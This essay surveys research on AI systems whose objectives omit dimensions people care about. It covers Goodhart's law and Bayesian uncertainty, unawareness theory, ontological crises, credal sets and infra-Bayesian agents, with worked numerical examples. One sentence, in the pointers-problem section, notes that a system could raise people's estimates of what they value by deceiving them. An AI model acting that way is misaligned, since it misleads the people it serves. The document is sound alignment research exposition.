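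In their example, a robot arm learned to move cups from a shelf to a table using three features: efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect, computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot identified the right preference with the highest available β. A real person's less tidy demonstration led to the same preference with a lower β. The researchers then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's body. Distance from the body was not one of the three features, and the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the candidates, at the lowest values of β.

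A robot in that state can stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and carry on. Ignoring the input keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the cup still passes too close to the person.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake an unlisted wish for noise. In the school example, facilities leave 64 per cent of the variation in ratings unexplained, which should signal to a careful learner that something is missing. If the correlation between facilities and behaviour were 0.95, only about 10 per cent would be unexplained, and that could easily look like ordinary disagreement among parents. The more closely facilities track behaviour during training, the harder it is to detect that behaviour was left out, although cutting the break staff would do just as much harm.

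They expect this confusion to be more common with richer sets of hypotheses, since some candidate will fit almost any single input. They propose getting much more input from the person, because eventually no candidate will fit all of it. This complicates Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of too many features. Extra features make it less likely that an important one is missing, but they can make it harder to notice when one is.

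### Does Bayesian uncertainty defeat Goodhart's law?

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has made a much stronger claim for uncertainty. Abram Demski's *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* quotes him as writing that if designers properly account for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Armstrong accepts that some of this uncertainty may be "unknown and unimaginable to us", and so absent from the system's model, but he thinks there are ways to deal with the problem anyway.

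Demski replies that an average of slightly wrong utility functions is itself a slightly wrong utility function. It may withstand more optimisation than any one of them, but he sees no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount. He agrees that a system can learn from experience to correct estimates that tend to be too high, but this helps much less with extreme outcomes, because the system has rarely or never encountered them.

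He also argues that spreading belief over several objectives does not make a system satisfy them all. In an example from the discussion of his post, a system gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. It has no reason to make some of each, because ignoring staples and turning everything into paperclips has the same expected value as an even split. It would serve both goals if it could make an object that counts as both and uses less than twice the material of a paperclip or a staple.

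The probability on true utility therefore determines how much it counts in trade-offs against the other candidates, but doesn't reserve any share of the resources for it. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1, and true utility has a probability of 0.4. An outcome that scores 0 on true utility and 1 on all the others has an expected score of 0.6, which is higher than the 0.4 for an outcome that scores 1 on true utility and 0 on the others. Without further assumptions, true utility is guaranteed some protection only if its probability is above one half. Demski adds that the typical case should be better than this, because real candidates all have to fit the same evidence about people and so would probably overlap a good deal.

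Armstrong answered that the one-half rule holds only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If utility falls steeply when something important is lost, the system will stop before losing much of it. The earlier world shows how far this helps. Its budget is x + y ≤ 4, and its true utility is −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ, which is at most −0.5. Suppose the system divides its belief between this true utility and a wrong function that counts only x.

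| Probability on true utility | Final value of y | Final true utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.6 | −1.5 |
| 10% | −3.7 | −13 |
| 1% | −7.2 | −143 |
| 0% | −10 | −1,024 |

Armstrong is right that steep losses limit the damage, and even a 1 per cent probability prevents most of it. But the figures depend on how the two functions are scaled. If the wrong function awards ten points per unit of x instead of one, the result at 10 per cent drops from −13 to about −130. And if y is unlisted, so that none of the candidates includes it, the bottom row applies.

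Demski's other main objection is that the Bayesian argument needs realisability, meaning that the truth must be among the hypotheses the system considers. A system is a small part of a world far more complicated than any model it can hold, and people may not have an exact utility function to find. Armstrong agrees that his approach needs realisability but thinks he can secure it by definition. He defines the desired utility function as the output of a specified process for working out human preferences, so the right answer is in the set of candidate functions as long as that set is large enough.

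This guarantees that the system has the right answer to its designers' question, but whether that answer includes everything people care about depends on the process. The answer could include a dimension that nobody can name today if the process lets people encounter new situations and form new concepts, but not if it only sorts through their present judgements.

### Discounting for what the system doesn't know

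Roger Dearnaley thinks that a competent reasoner would allow for its own ignorance. In *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning*, he assumes that a real system's list of hypotheses probably doesn't include the true one, so the probabilities it assigns are themselves uncertain. He calls this Knightian uncertainty, which other researchers represent with sets of probabilities. He recommends that the system keep error bars on its probabilities, work out how much this uncertainty could change the value of each option, and choose using a cautious estimate of that value.

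The size of the discount depends on how many options the system compares, since the option that looks best among many is likely to be overrated. Dearnaley suggests subtracting two standard deviations when there are about 40 serious contenders with independent errors, and five when there are about 200,000. Applying his reasoning for 40 options to the larger number gives about 4.4 on a bell curve, so five is slightly more cautious. The discount grows slowly with the number of options, so a rough count is enough. The discount has to be larger if the errors are heavy-tailed.

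The discount is only as accurate as the error bars used to calculate it. The uncertainty in the school system's prediction for its plan was 0.016, so subtracting five standard deviations lowers the predicted gain from 1.2 to 1.12, and the plan goes ahead. Those error bars cover uncertainty about the weights on the two listed features but not the chance that the list is incomplete, which is the real source of error. The system would need wider error bars based on something else, such as how often similar models have turned out to lack something important.

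Dearnaley has a separate rule that when a plan leads to an unfamiliar situation, the system should search for new hypotheses that fit all the past evidence but imply that the plan is impossible or less valuable than it looks. This is more promising for an unlisted dimension, because the system can treat a situation with caution without representing what might be wrong with it. But the situation has to look unfamiliar. A system that records only facilities and test scores would find nothing unusual about a school with excellent facilities and badly behaved pupils. If it also records behaviour, it can detect that this combination is rare, even though none of its candidate utility functions mentions behaviour. A dimension missing from a system's model of human values may therefore still get some protection if it is present in the system's model of the world.

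## Can anyone reason about a dimension they have no concept of?

A system can be cautious about a feature it records but does not value, though not about one that neither it nor its designer has any concept of. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, distinguishes this second case, called unawareness, from two milder kinds of ignorance. Under risk, people can list every relevant possibility and give each a probability. Under ambiguity, they can make the list but have trouble with the probabilities, and under unawareness they can't complete the list.

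Unawareness also differs from giving something a probability of zero. A person who is certain that it won't rain tomorrow should be willing to bet everything she owns on a dry day. If she had never thought of rain, she would have no reason to bet either way. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) uses this difference as a test, counting someone as unaware of an event if she acts as though the event and its opposite both had zero probability. No ordinary probability distribution allows that, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

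### An impossibility theorem

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each a complete description of how the world might be. An event is the set of states in which some statement is true, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, asked whether such a model has room for unawareness. One of their examples is a man who signs a contract to build a house without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out the driveway he wants. They require three things of his unawareness:

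- *Plausibility*: if he is unaware of the regulation, he doesn't know about it, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know.
- *KU introspection*: he never knows that he is unaware of this particular regulation.
- *AU introspection*: if he is unaware of the regulation, he is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each of these properties seems obviously right. Standard models add a fourth, necessitation, under which people know whatever is true in every state. Together, the four imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything.

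To see why, suppose the man is unaware of the regulation, and let W be the statement that he is unaware of it. By AU introspection, he is unaware of W. Plausibility then implies that he doesn't know that he doesn't know W. But by KU introspection he never knows W, so "he doesn't know W" is true in every state. By necessitation, he knows anything that is true in every state, so he does know that he doesn't know W. This is a contradiction. With Ω for the set of all states, K for knowing, U for being unaware and ¬ for "not", the whole argument is

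U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. If a model instead assumes, as many do, that anyone who knows one event knows every event it implies, then a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues then drop both assumptions and require only that someone who is aware of a statement knows trivial truths about it, such as that the regulation either exists or doesn't. Even then, a person who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

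Economists had hoped to represent unawareness by letting people overlook what their evidence implies. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from earlier work, a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at a canine one. Neither animal makes a sound, so Sherlock Holmes concludes that nobody broke in. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks the intruder could have been a human, a dog or nobody at all. He doesn't know whether a human broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, which looks like unawareness. But the model also implies that Watson is aware that he is unaware of the possibility of a human intruder, which makes no sense.

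The theorem has critics. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation is incompatible with real unawareness, so it can't count against the standard model, and he proposes a revised version of the model. Any such revision must also address the second theorem, which doesn't assume full necessitation. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) denies that the 1998 paper establishes its claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard models can handle at least two of them. The theorem is therefore safest when read as a result about one demanding notion, the complete lack of a concept, which is also the notion that matters for unconceived dimensions.

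Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the standard model's use of states as both the analyst's descriptions of how the world might be and the possibilities in the person's mind. If the man has never thought of the regulation, the possibilities in his mind should contain nothing about it, true or false.

### Giving people poorer worlds

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by separating these jobs. It replaces the single set of states with a lattice of state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer space, with the same description minus the vocabulary the poorer space lacks.

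A school's teacher may or may not be kind, and the school may or may not have academic freedom. The richest space describes both facts and has four states, one for each combination. Below it are two spaces of two states each, one describing only kindness and the other only academic freedom. At the bottom is a space with a single state that describes neither, which makes nine states in all. The event "the school has academic freedom" contains the three states where this is true, two in the richest space and one in the space for academic freedom. Its negation contains the three states where it is false. The remaining three states belong to neither because they don't describe academic freedom.

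A six-year-old who has never heard of academic freedom considers only states in the space for kindness. She doesn't know that the school has academic freedom, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know, because her states can't express either fact. The proof of the impossibility theorem now fails at one step. Necessitation still holds, so she knows any statement that is true in every state. But the statement that she doesn't know she is unaware of academic freedom is true only in the states that can express it, and some can't, so necessitation doesn't imply that she knows it.

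In the lattice, people can also reason about what others are unaware of. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, which Schipper's survey also uses, a firm is worth $100 a share. Its owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce this by $20 but has never thought of an innovation that might add $20. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Each knows that the other has missed something. At a price of $100, the owner expects to sell shares worth $100 or $80, and the buyer expects to get shares worth $100 or $120, so both want to trade. Standard theory rules out purely speculative trades between rational people who never believe anything false, but here neither side is wrong about anything it can describe.

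Only someone outside the example can draw the full lattice, because showing it to the buyer would make him aware of the lawsuit. Likewise, a parent can use the theory to describe what her six-year-old is missing, but not to list what she is missing herself. She can know at most that she is probably missing something. KU introspection allows this, since it only rules out knowing that one is unaware of a specific thing.

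### What to believe after a discovery

People sometimes acquire a new concept and then have to fit it in with what they already believed. Bayes' rule can't do this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities they have already considered. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes a rule for adding new ones. A new outcome takes some probability from the old events, but the ratios between the old events' probabilities stay the same.

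Suppose a patient thinks a drug has a 0.6 chance of working and a 0.4 chance of failing. Her doctor then describes a third outcome she had never conceived of, a reaction that forces people to stop the treatment, and she gives it a probability of 0.2. The other two probabilities shrink proportionally, to 0.48 and 0.32, so success is still one and a half times as likely as failure. If she later learns that she is immune to the reaction, Bayes' rule returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule for adding the new outcome is called "reverse" Bayesianism because it reverses this update.

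Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice, mainly that a discovery doesn't change how someone ranks two options that differ only in the old states. Before the discovery, the patient is indifferent between winning $40 if the drug works and $60 if it fails, because each bet is worth $24 on average. She should still be indifferent afterwards, provided both bets pay the same if the reaction occurs, so success must remain one and a half times as likely as failure.

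The rule does not determine the 0.2. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities people start with either. The comparison is fair, but someone worried about an outcome she hasn't conceived of needs the missing number more than any other, and the rule applies only after she has conceived of the outcome.

The answer also depends on how the patient describes her discovery. If the reaction happens only to people the drug has cured, it is part of the old event "success", and keeping the old ratio means that success as a whole stays at 0.6.

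| Outcome | Before | Reaction as a new outcome | Reaction as a part of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, no reaction | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Drug fails | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| Reaction | not considered | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both columns follow the rule, but they disagree about whether a trouble-free cure is still more likely than failure.

More basically, Schipper questions why someone should keep her old ratios after learning that the list they rested on was defective. He thinks the rule is more plausible for minor discoveries than for transformative ones, and he shows that a little self-doubt can lead someone to violate it. In one version of his example, a person is 99 per cent confident that two events are equally likely and 1 per cent confident that the first is twice as likely. She acts on whichever belief has the most support. A discovery then splits her main belief into 100 versions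 with 0.99 per cent each, while the rival keeps its 1 per cent and becomes her new choice. If she averaged over all her beliefs instead of picking one, the old ratio would survive. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosen the rule differently, by letting a discovery eliminate some states that had seemed possible.

For goal dimensions, the bigger difficulty is about value. Karni and Vierø assume that a discovery doesn't change how people rank gambles over the old outcomes. Schipper reports that he and Ma tested this assumption experimentally and could not reject it, but their participants only learned of additional lottery prizes. Conceiving of a new goal dimension is more like the six-year-old growing up and learning what academic freedom is. She had given "a kind teacher and long playtimes" a single value, but she now sees that this description covers schools she would rank very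 differently. She has to revalue her old outcomes, which reverse Bayesianism assumes she will not need to do.

### Putting a number on "something else"

People who have been surprised before can expect to be surprised again. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) therefore includes a catch-all outcome, "none of the above", in the decision maker's list of outcomes. It has a probability and a utility, which is low if the unknown frightens her and high if it excites her.

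Their main example compares two drugs, an old one with a long record and a new one that did better in trials but might have side effects nobody has imagined. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The old drug has a 0.6 chance of success and otherwise fails, so it is worth 0.6. The new drug has a 0.65 chance of success, a 0.15 chance of failure and a 0.2 chance of x, the outcome nobody has imagined. It is worth 0.65 + 0.2u, where u is the utility of x, so the patient should take it if u is above −0.25. Two patients who agree about every probability can make opposite choices because one is more afraid of the unknown.

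An observer can detect this fear. If a patient would rather bet on the new drug working than on the old one working, but takes the old one anyway, she must be considering something besides success and failure. Karni and Vierø use such choices as evidence that a person is aware of her own unawareness.

The theory doesn't determine what u should be, however. If a person's choices satisfy the axioms, an observer can work out her value of u from them, but the axioms allow a reckless value as well as a prudent one. She can think about what ordinary outcomes would be like and change her mind about them, but she can't do this for x, which has to cover both an unexpected cure and an unexpected catastrophe with a single number. Karni and Vierø describe an alternative by the economists Grant and Quiggin, who use two unknown outcomes, one better than anything on the list and one worse. This separates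 good surprises from bad ones, but it assumes that every surprise is extreme.

Experience gives somewhat more guidance about the probability of x. Schipper gives the example of someone drawing balls from an urn. She expects red half the time, blue a quarter of the time and a colour she hasn't seen a quarter of the time. If she then draws a green ball, she might keep the same probabilities for red and blue, give green 1/16 and leave 3/16 for colours still unseen. But a discovery can make people feel more ignorant. Karni and Vierø contrast the exploration of the Earth, which left fewer regions to find, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which raised new questions. They allow the probability of x to fall, rise or stay the same after a discovery, and their axioms connecting beliefs before and after it don't determine which.

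The catch-all affects a choice only if some options are more likely than others to lead to it. If both drugs had a 0.2 chance of an unimagined effect, 0.2u would cancel out of the comparison. A system with a "something else" term in its objective would similarly need some idea of which actions threaten whatever that term stands for. An action's unfamiliarity is one clue, but a familiar action can damage an unconceived dimension just as badly.

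Another limit is that x stands only for consequences that people eventually discover, because Karni and Vierø require that someone be able to settle every bet once the uncertainty is over. If a system steadily wore away something valuable and nobody ever noticed, the loss would not count as an instance of x.

### When concepts don't match

All these theories add new concepts without changing the meanings of the old ones. In the lattice of Heifetz and colleagues, every state in a richer space corresponds to exactly one state in a poorer space below it. New concepts do not always map onto old ones this way. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers a system whose utility function is defined on the states of its model of the world. If the system replaces this model with a better one, those states may no longer exist, and it then has no way to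 score outcomes. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the system's model of its environment.

He proposes to translate the utility function by matching states in the two models according to how they behave. The system looks for the correspondence that makes the effects of its actions as similar as possible in both models. Each new state then gets the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

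Suppose a system models a river as either clear, worth 1, or cloudy, worth 0. Its new model also includes dissolved lead, which doesn't affect how the water looks or how it responds to anything the system can do. Clear water behaves like the old "clear" with or without lead, so it gets a value of 1 in both cases. Translating the old utility function into the new model this way preserves what it contained but gives no weight to lead. A person who had wanted clear water would react differently on hearing about the lead, because she wanted the water to be clean and had taken its clear look as evidence that it was.

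The alignment researcher John Wentworth generalises this point in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that people's values depend on latent variables in their own models of the world, meaning things they infer rather than observe, such as whether water is clean or a friend is happy. To serve those values, a system has to find what corresponds to these variables in its own model or in the world. It can't just maximise people's estimates of the variables, because it could do that by deceiving them. Sometimes a variable may have no counterpart. If someone wants to please the spirits of her ancestors and there are no spirits, it is unclear what a system with an accurate model of the world should do for her.

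This makes realisability harder to satisfy than it first appears. A system may have a far richer model of the world than any human and still have no single variable that matches "clean" or "happy". It can therefore lack dimensions of human value, and its designers can also lack some of its concepts.

Chess provides some evidence about translation in the other direction. DeepMind's AlphaZero became stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its internal activity for patterns that might represent chess concepts. They kept the concepts that they could teach to a weaker version of the system and that appeared to go beyond what human games contain. They then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, first as a test and then with AlphaZero's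 solutions. All four did better on new positions of the same kind than they had on the first test.

This suggests that people can learn a concept from examples even when nobody has a name for it, so they could later form a concept of a dimension they can't yet conceive of. But only four players took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unusual kind of puzzle. The researchers had also discarded concepts that a weaker system couldn't learn, so the study provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts humans could grasp. The grandmasters may also have chosen better moves by finding their own rule that works in similar positions, rather than by learning AlphaZero's concept.

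The concepts were also about how to win, a goal the grandmasters already had. They could recognise a good lesson because it led to stronger play. Someone learning a new goal dimension can't check a lesson this way, because the lesson is about what should count as a good result.

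## Do sets of probabilities handle unlisted dimensions better than a single one?

Karni and Vierø's theory requires one probability and one utility for the catch-all outcome but doesn't specify what either should be. A designer might find it easier to give a range. Even if she can't say what an unlisted dimension is worth, she may be willing to set an upper limit on its worth. She could then look for actions that do acceptably well across the whole range.

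A famous betting puzzle shows why someone might use ranges of probabilities. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability assignment fits both choices. The first requires red to be more likely than blue, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow wins either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that the choices make sense for someone who dislikes unknown odds and lets the probability of blue lie anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

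The philosopher Isaac Levi used the term "credal set" for a set of probability distributions that represents someone's beliefs. Such a set is usually closed and convex, which means it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around these sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion. The lower expectation of an option is the smallest expected value that any member gives it. A bet that pays 1 if it wins has a lower expectation of 1/3 on red, 0 on blue, 1/3 on "red or yellow" and 2/3 on "blue or yellow", which matches the common preferences.

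When the members disagree about which option is best, the system needs a rule for choosing:

- *Maximin* picks the option with the highest lower expectation. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms about preference in 1989.
- *Maximality*, which Walley favoured, rules out an option only if there is some alternative that every member prefers to it.
- *E-admissibility*, Levi's rule, permits an option only if at least one member ranks it first.

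### Three options and one unlisted dimension

Suppose option A raises the proxy by 10 and changes an unlisted dimension by 1 unit. Option B raises the proxy by 4 and changes the same dimension by 0.1 units. Doing nothing changes neither. Nobody knows whether the change is good or bad, so the value of one unit, v, could be anywhere between −W and W. The three options are worth 10 + v, 4 + 0.1v and 0, and the credal set contains every distribution of v over that range.

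A system with a single prior that is symmetric around zero always picks A, because A has an expected value of 10 and B has 4, whether W is 1 or a million. Similarly, a robot that used average weights would have driven across the lava.

Under maximin, A is worth 10 − W and B is worth 4 − 0.1W. The system picks A if W is below about 6.7, B if W is between about 6.7 and 40, and neither if W is above 40.

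| W | Lower expectation of A | Lower expectation of B | Maximin picks | Maximality permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | A | A |
| 20 | −10 | 2 | B | A or B |
| 50 | −40 | −1 | Nothing | All three |

E-admissibility permits the same options as maximality here, but the two rules can differ. Suppose W is 20 and option C raises the proxy by 6 while changing the dimension by 0.5 units. C beats A if v is −20 and beats B if v is 20, so neither A nor B is better than C in every case, and maximality permits C. But A is better than C whenever v is above −8, and B is better than C whenever v is below −5. At least one of them therefore beats C at every value of v, so E-admissibility rules C out.

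### Where the numbers come from

The credal set makes the system cautious about an unnamed dimension, which the symmetric prior could not do. But how cautious it is depends entirely on W and on how much each option disturbs the dimension. When W is 5, the set doesn't change the choice, and when W is 50, maximin rejects every action. If B disturbed the dimension by 0.01 units instead of 0.1, maximin would still choose B with W as high as 400.

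Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, points out that almost nobody believes in exact probabilities such as a 0.50496847 chance of rain. He concludes that the real argument is about how imprecise beliefs should be in a particular case, which in this example means arguing about W. A designer could look at past projects that damaged something nobody had thought about and use the worst of those losses as a guide, but that record would include only losses that somebody eventually noticed.

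The size of the disturbance is just as hard to obtain, because "one unit" of an unnamed dimension requires a general way to measure how much an action changes the world. If the designer assumed that A and B disturb the dimension equally, v would cancel out, as the catch-all did in the choice between drugs, and A would beat B whatever W is.

The example also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. With W above 40, a maximin system would do nothing, which might mean switching itself off. But suppose the unlisted dimension will change by 0.2 units if the system does nothing, and B would limit the change to 0.1. Doing nothing then has a lower expectation of −0.2W, so B beats it for every W. Whether the rule recommends acting therefore depends on what would happen without the system.

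### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning built on sets of probabilities. It aims to avoid the realisability assumption that Bayesian methods need. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that a very capable system can never count on realisability, because the world it tries to model contains the system itself and may contain other, more complex systems.

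A learner whose hypotheses are all false may or may not find a good approximation. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of a learner that believes it is watching flips of a coin with a fixed, unknown bias. The sequence is actually 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads, and it puts the chance of another head at 2/3. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run it favours tails by about two to one, just before a run of 64 heads. Its estimate never converges, however much data it gets.

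An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Diffractor and Kosoy's example is the hypothesis that every other bit in a sequence is a 0. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which this is true, and those distributions can differ in any way on the remaining bits. A system can learn that the pattern holds, and benefit from it, without modelling anything else. When it evaluates a plan, it assumes that the open parts will turn out as badly as the hypothesis allows. Researchers call whatever picks this worst case "Murphy".

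Gelb also shows how this can protect a system from a better-informed opponent. Omega, a predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. It offers Bob a bet on one of them, in which he wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his choice of answer doesn't affect whether it is correct, so he expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega predicts his answers and asks whichever question he will get wrong. He wins only if he would answer both correctly, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that includes every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet loses money on average under some distribution in that set, so she declines and loses nothing.

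### What an a-measure adds

A set of ordinary probability distributions isn't enough for a system that learns as it goes, because updating each distribution separately can make the system abandon its own best plan. Diffractor and Kosoy illustrate this with a fair coin. The system sees the coin land, then says "heads" or "tails", and it is in one of two environments:

- In COPY, it earns 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise.
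- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The system has no probabilities for the two environments. If the coin lands tails, it should say "tails", because that helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the system's expected reward, calculated before the coin lands, for each thing it might say after heads.

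| Plan if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The maximin plan is to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the system updates in the ordinary way, it discards the possibility of tails. Saying "heads" then earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the system no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

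To avoid this, the system has to remember what it would have expected to earn if the coin had landed tails, which was 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. An a-measure, short for affine measure, stores this information alongside the probabilities. It has the form (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is the weight on it, and b is the value carried over from possibilities that the system has ruled out. The value of a reward function f is

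λE[f] + b,

where E[f] is the expected value of f under μ. After heads, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these terms gives exactly the numbers in the table, so the system still says "tails". In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), a podcast interview, Kosoy names convex sets of a-measures as one of her group's additions to earlier work, together with part of the update rule and the link to guarantees from reinforcement learning.

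For an unlisted dimension, the a-measure mainly keeps a cautious system from changing its plans for bad reasons. It doesn't supply W, and if the original set omits a danger, a consistent update will omit it too.

### What the learner can guarantee

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) proves guarantees for a version of the bandit problem, one of the simplest kinds of learning problem. In the standard problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards, and observes the outcome. In Kosoy's version, each arm instead has a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary picks any distribution from that set in every round.

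She measures success by regret, the difference between what the learner earns and what it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets from the start. Suppose one arm always pays at least 0.3 on average and another at least 0.4. The learner is then measured against 0.4 per round, even if both arms often pay far more. For a large class of these problems, regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round becomes ten times smaller when the number of rounds goes from 10,000 to a million.

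This weakens the old realisability assumption, since the learner's hypotheses need to include only a true partial description of the world rather than a complete one. A designer can always include the hypothesis that anything might happen, which is certain to be true but guarantees nothing better than the worst possible reward. More informative hypotheses give better guarantees but are more likely to be false. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) calls the general guarantees available at the time "pretty weak", though it says the theory may bring researchers closer to the problem.

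A guarantee is also of little use if the calculations take too long to be practical. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm for a special case, where the arms and outcomes form balls in ordinary space and every relationship is linear. The learner keeps a region of average outcomes that it treats as possible, and plays an arm whose worst case within that region is best. If the average result falls far enough outside the region, the learner expands the region and chooses again. Each expansion is so large that only about log T of them can occur in T rounds. Regret grows roughly as √T, and no algorithm can do much better. A simpler version, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds before checking, has regret that grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the simpler version's regret over a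 million rounds is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the main algorithm.

Small changes to the problem make it NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that solves every case efficiently. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms form a shape with many flat faces, or if the equations multiply three quantities instead of two. The first case is not unusual, because a simplex is the natural shape for probabilities over a finite list of outcomes. In these variants, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. They describe the paper as a small step, and balls and linear equations are certainly very far from the real world.

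### Infra-Bayesian agents in simple games

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agents of this kind. They began with ordinary two-armed bandits and gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure that encoded the same beliefs as a Bayesian agent's. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory predicts.

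They then tested an environment where the chance of a reward changes every round in an unknown way, staying between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it misses out on 0.3 per round, when the chance is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2. An agent that always picks arm 1 can miss out on 0.5. The Bayesian agents each assumed one extreme case or another, so some of them picked arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led to arm 2, so the result shows only that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior.

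The agents also played a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor guesses the agent's choice before the agent makes it. A clear box contains $1, and a closed box contains $10 only if the predictor expected the agent to take the closed box alone. Taking only the closed box is the better policy when the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent followed the better policy at every level of accuracy. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved no learning.

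The last experiment comes closest to modelling a hidden danger. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In "risky" worlds, the arm with the better odds also sometimes gives a reward of -1,000. The Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each kind of world, while the infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worse of the two. The table shows each agent's regret relative to an agent that knows everything about the world.

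| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 0.015 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior wrongly treated the world as safe. The tradeoff was worse performance in safe worlds, where its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm there adds 0.4 to regret, so the median corresponds to 99 such pulls. This is consistent with runs of 100 pulls in which the agent almost never chose the better arm.

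Both agents had the trap among their hypotheses, and the Bayesian that did so badly gave it a probability of 1 per cent. The regret figures imply that the trap goes off in about 1 per cent of pulls, which makes the trapped arm worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 per pull in a risky world. A Bayesian that knew which arm paid more would therefore avoid the trapped arm if it put the chance of a risky world above 4 per cent. The experiment shows that worst-case reasoning protects a system against badly chosen probabilities for dangers it has listed. If neither agent had listed the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid it either.

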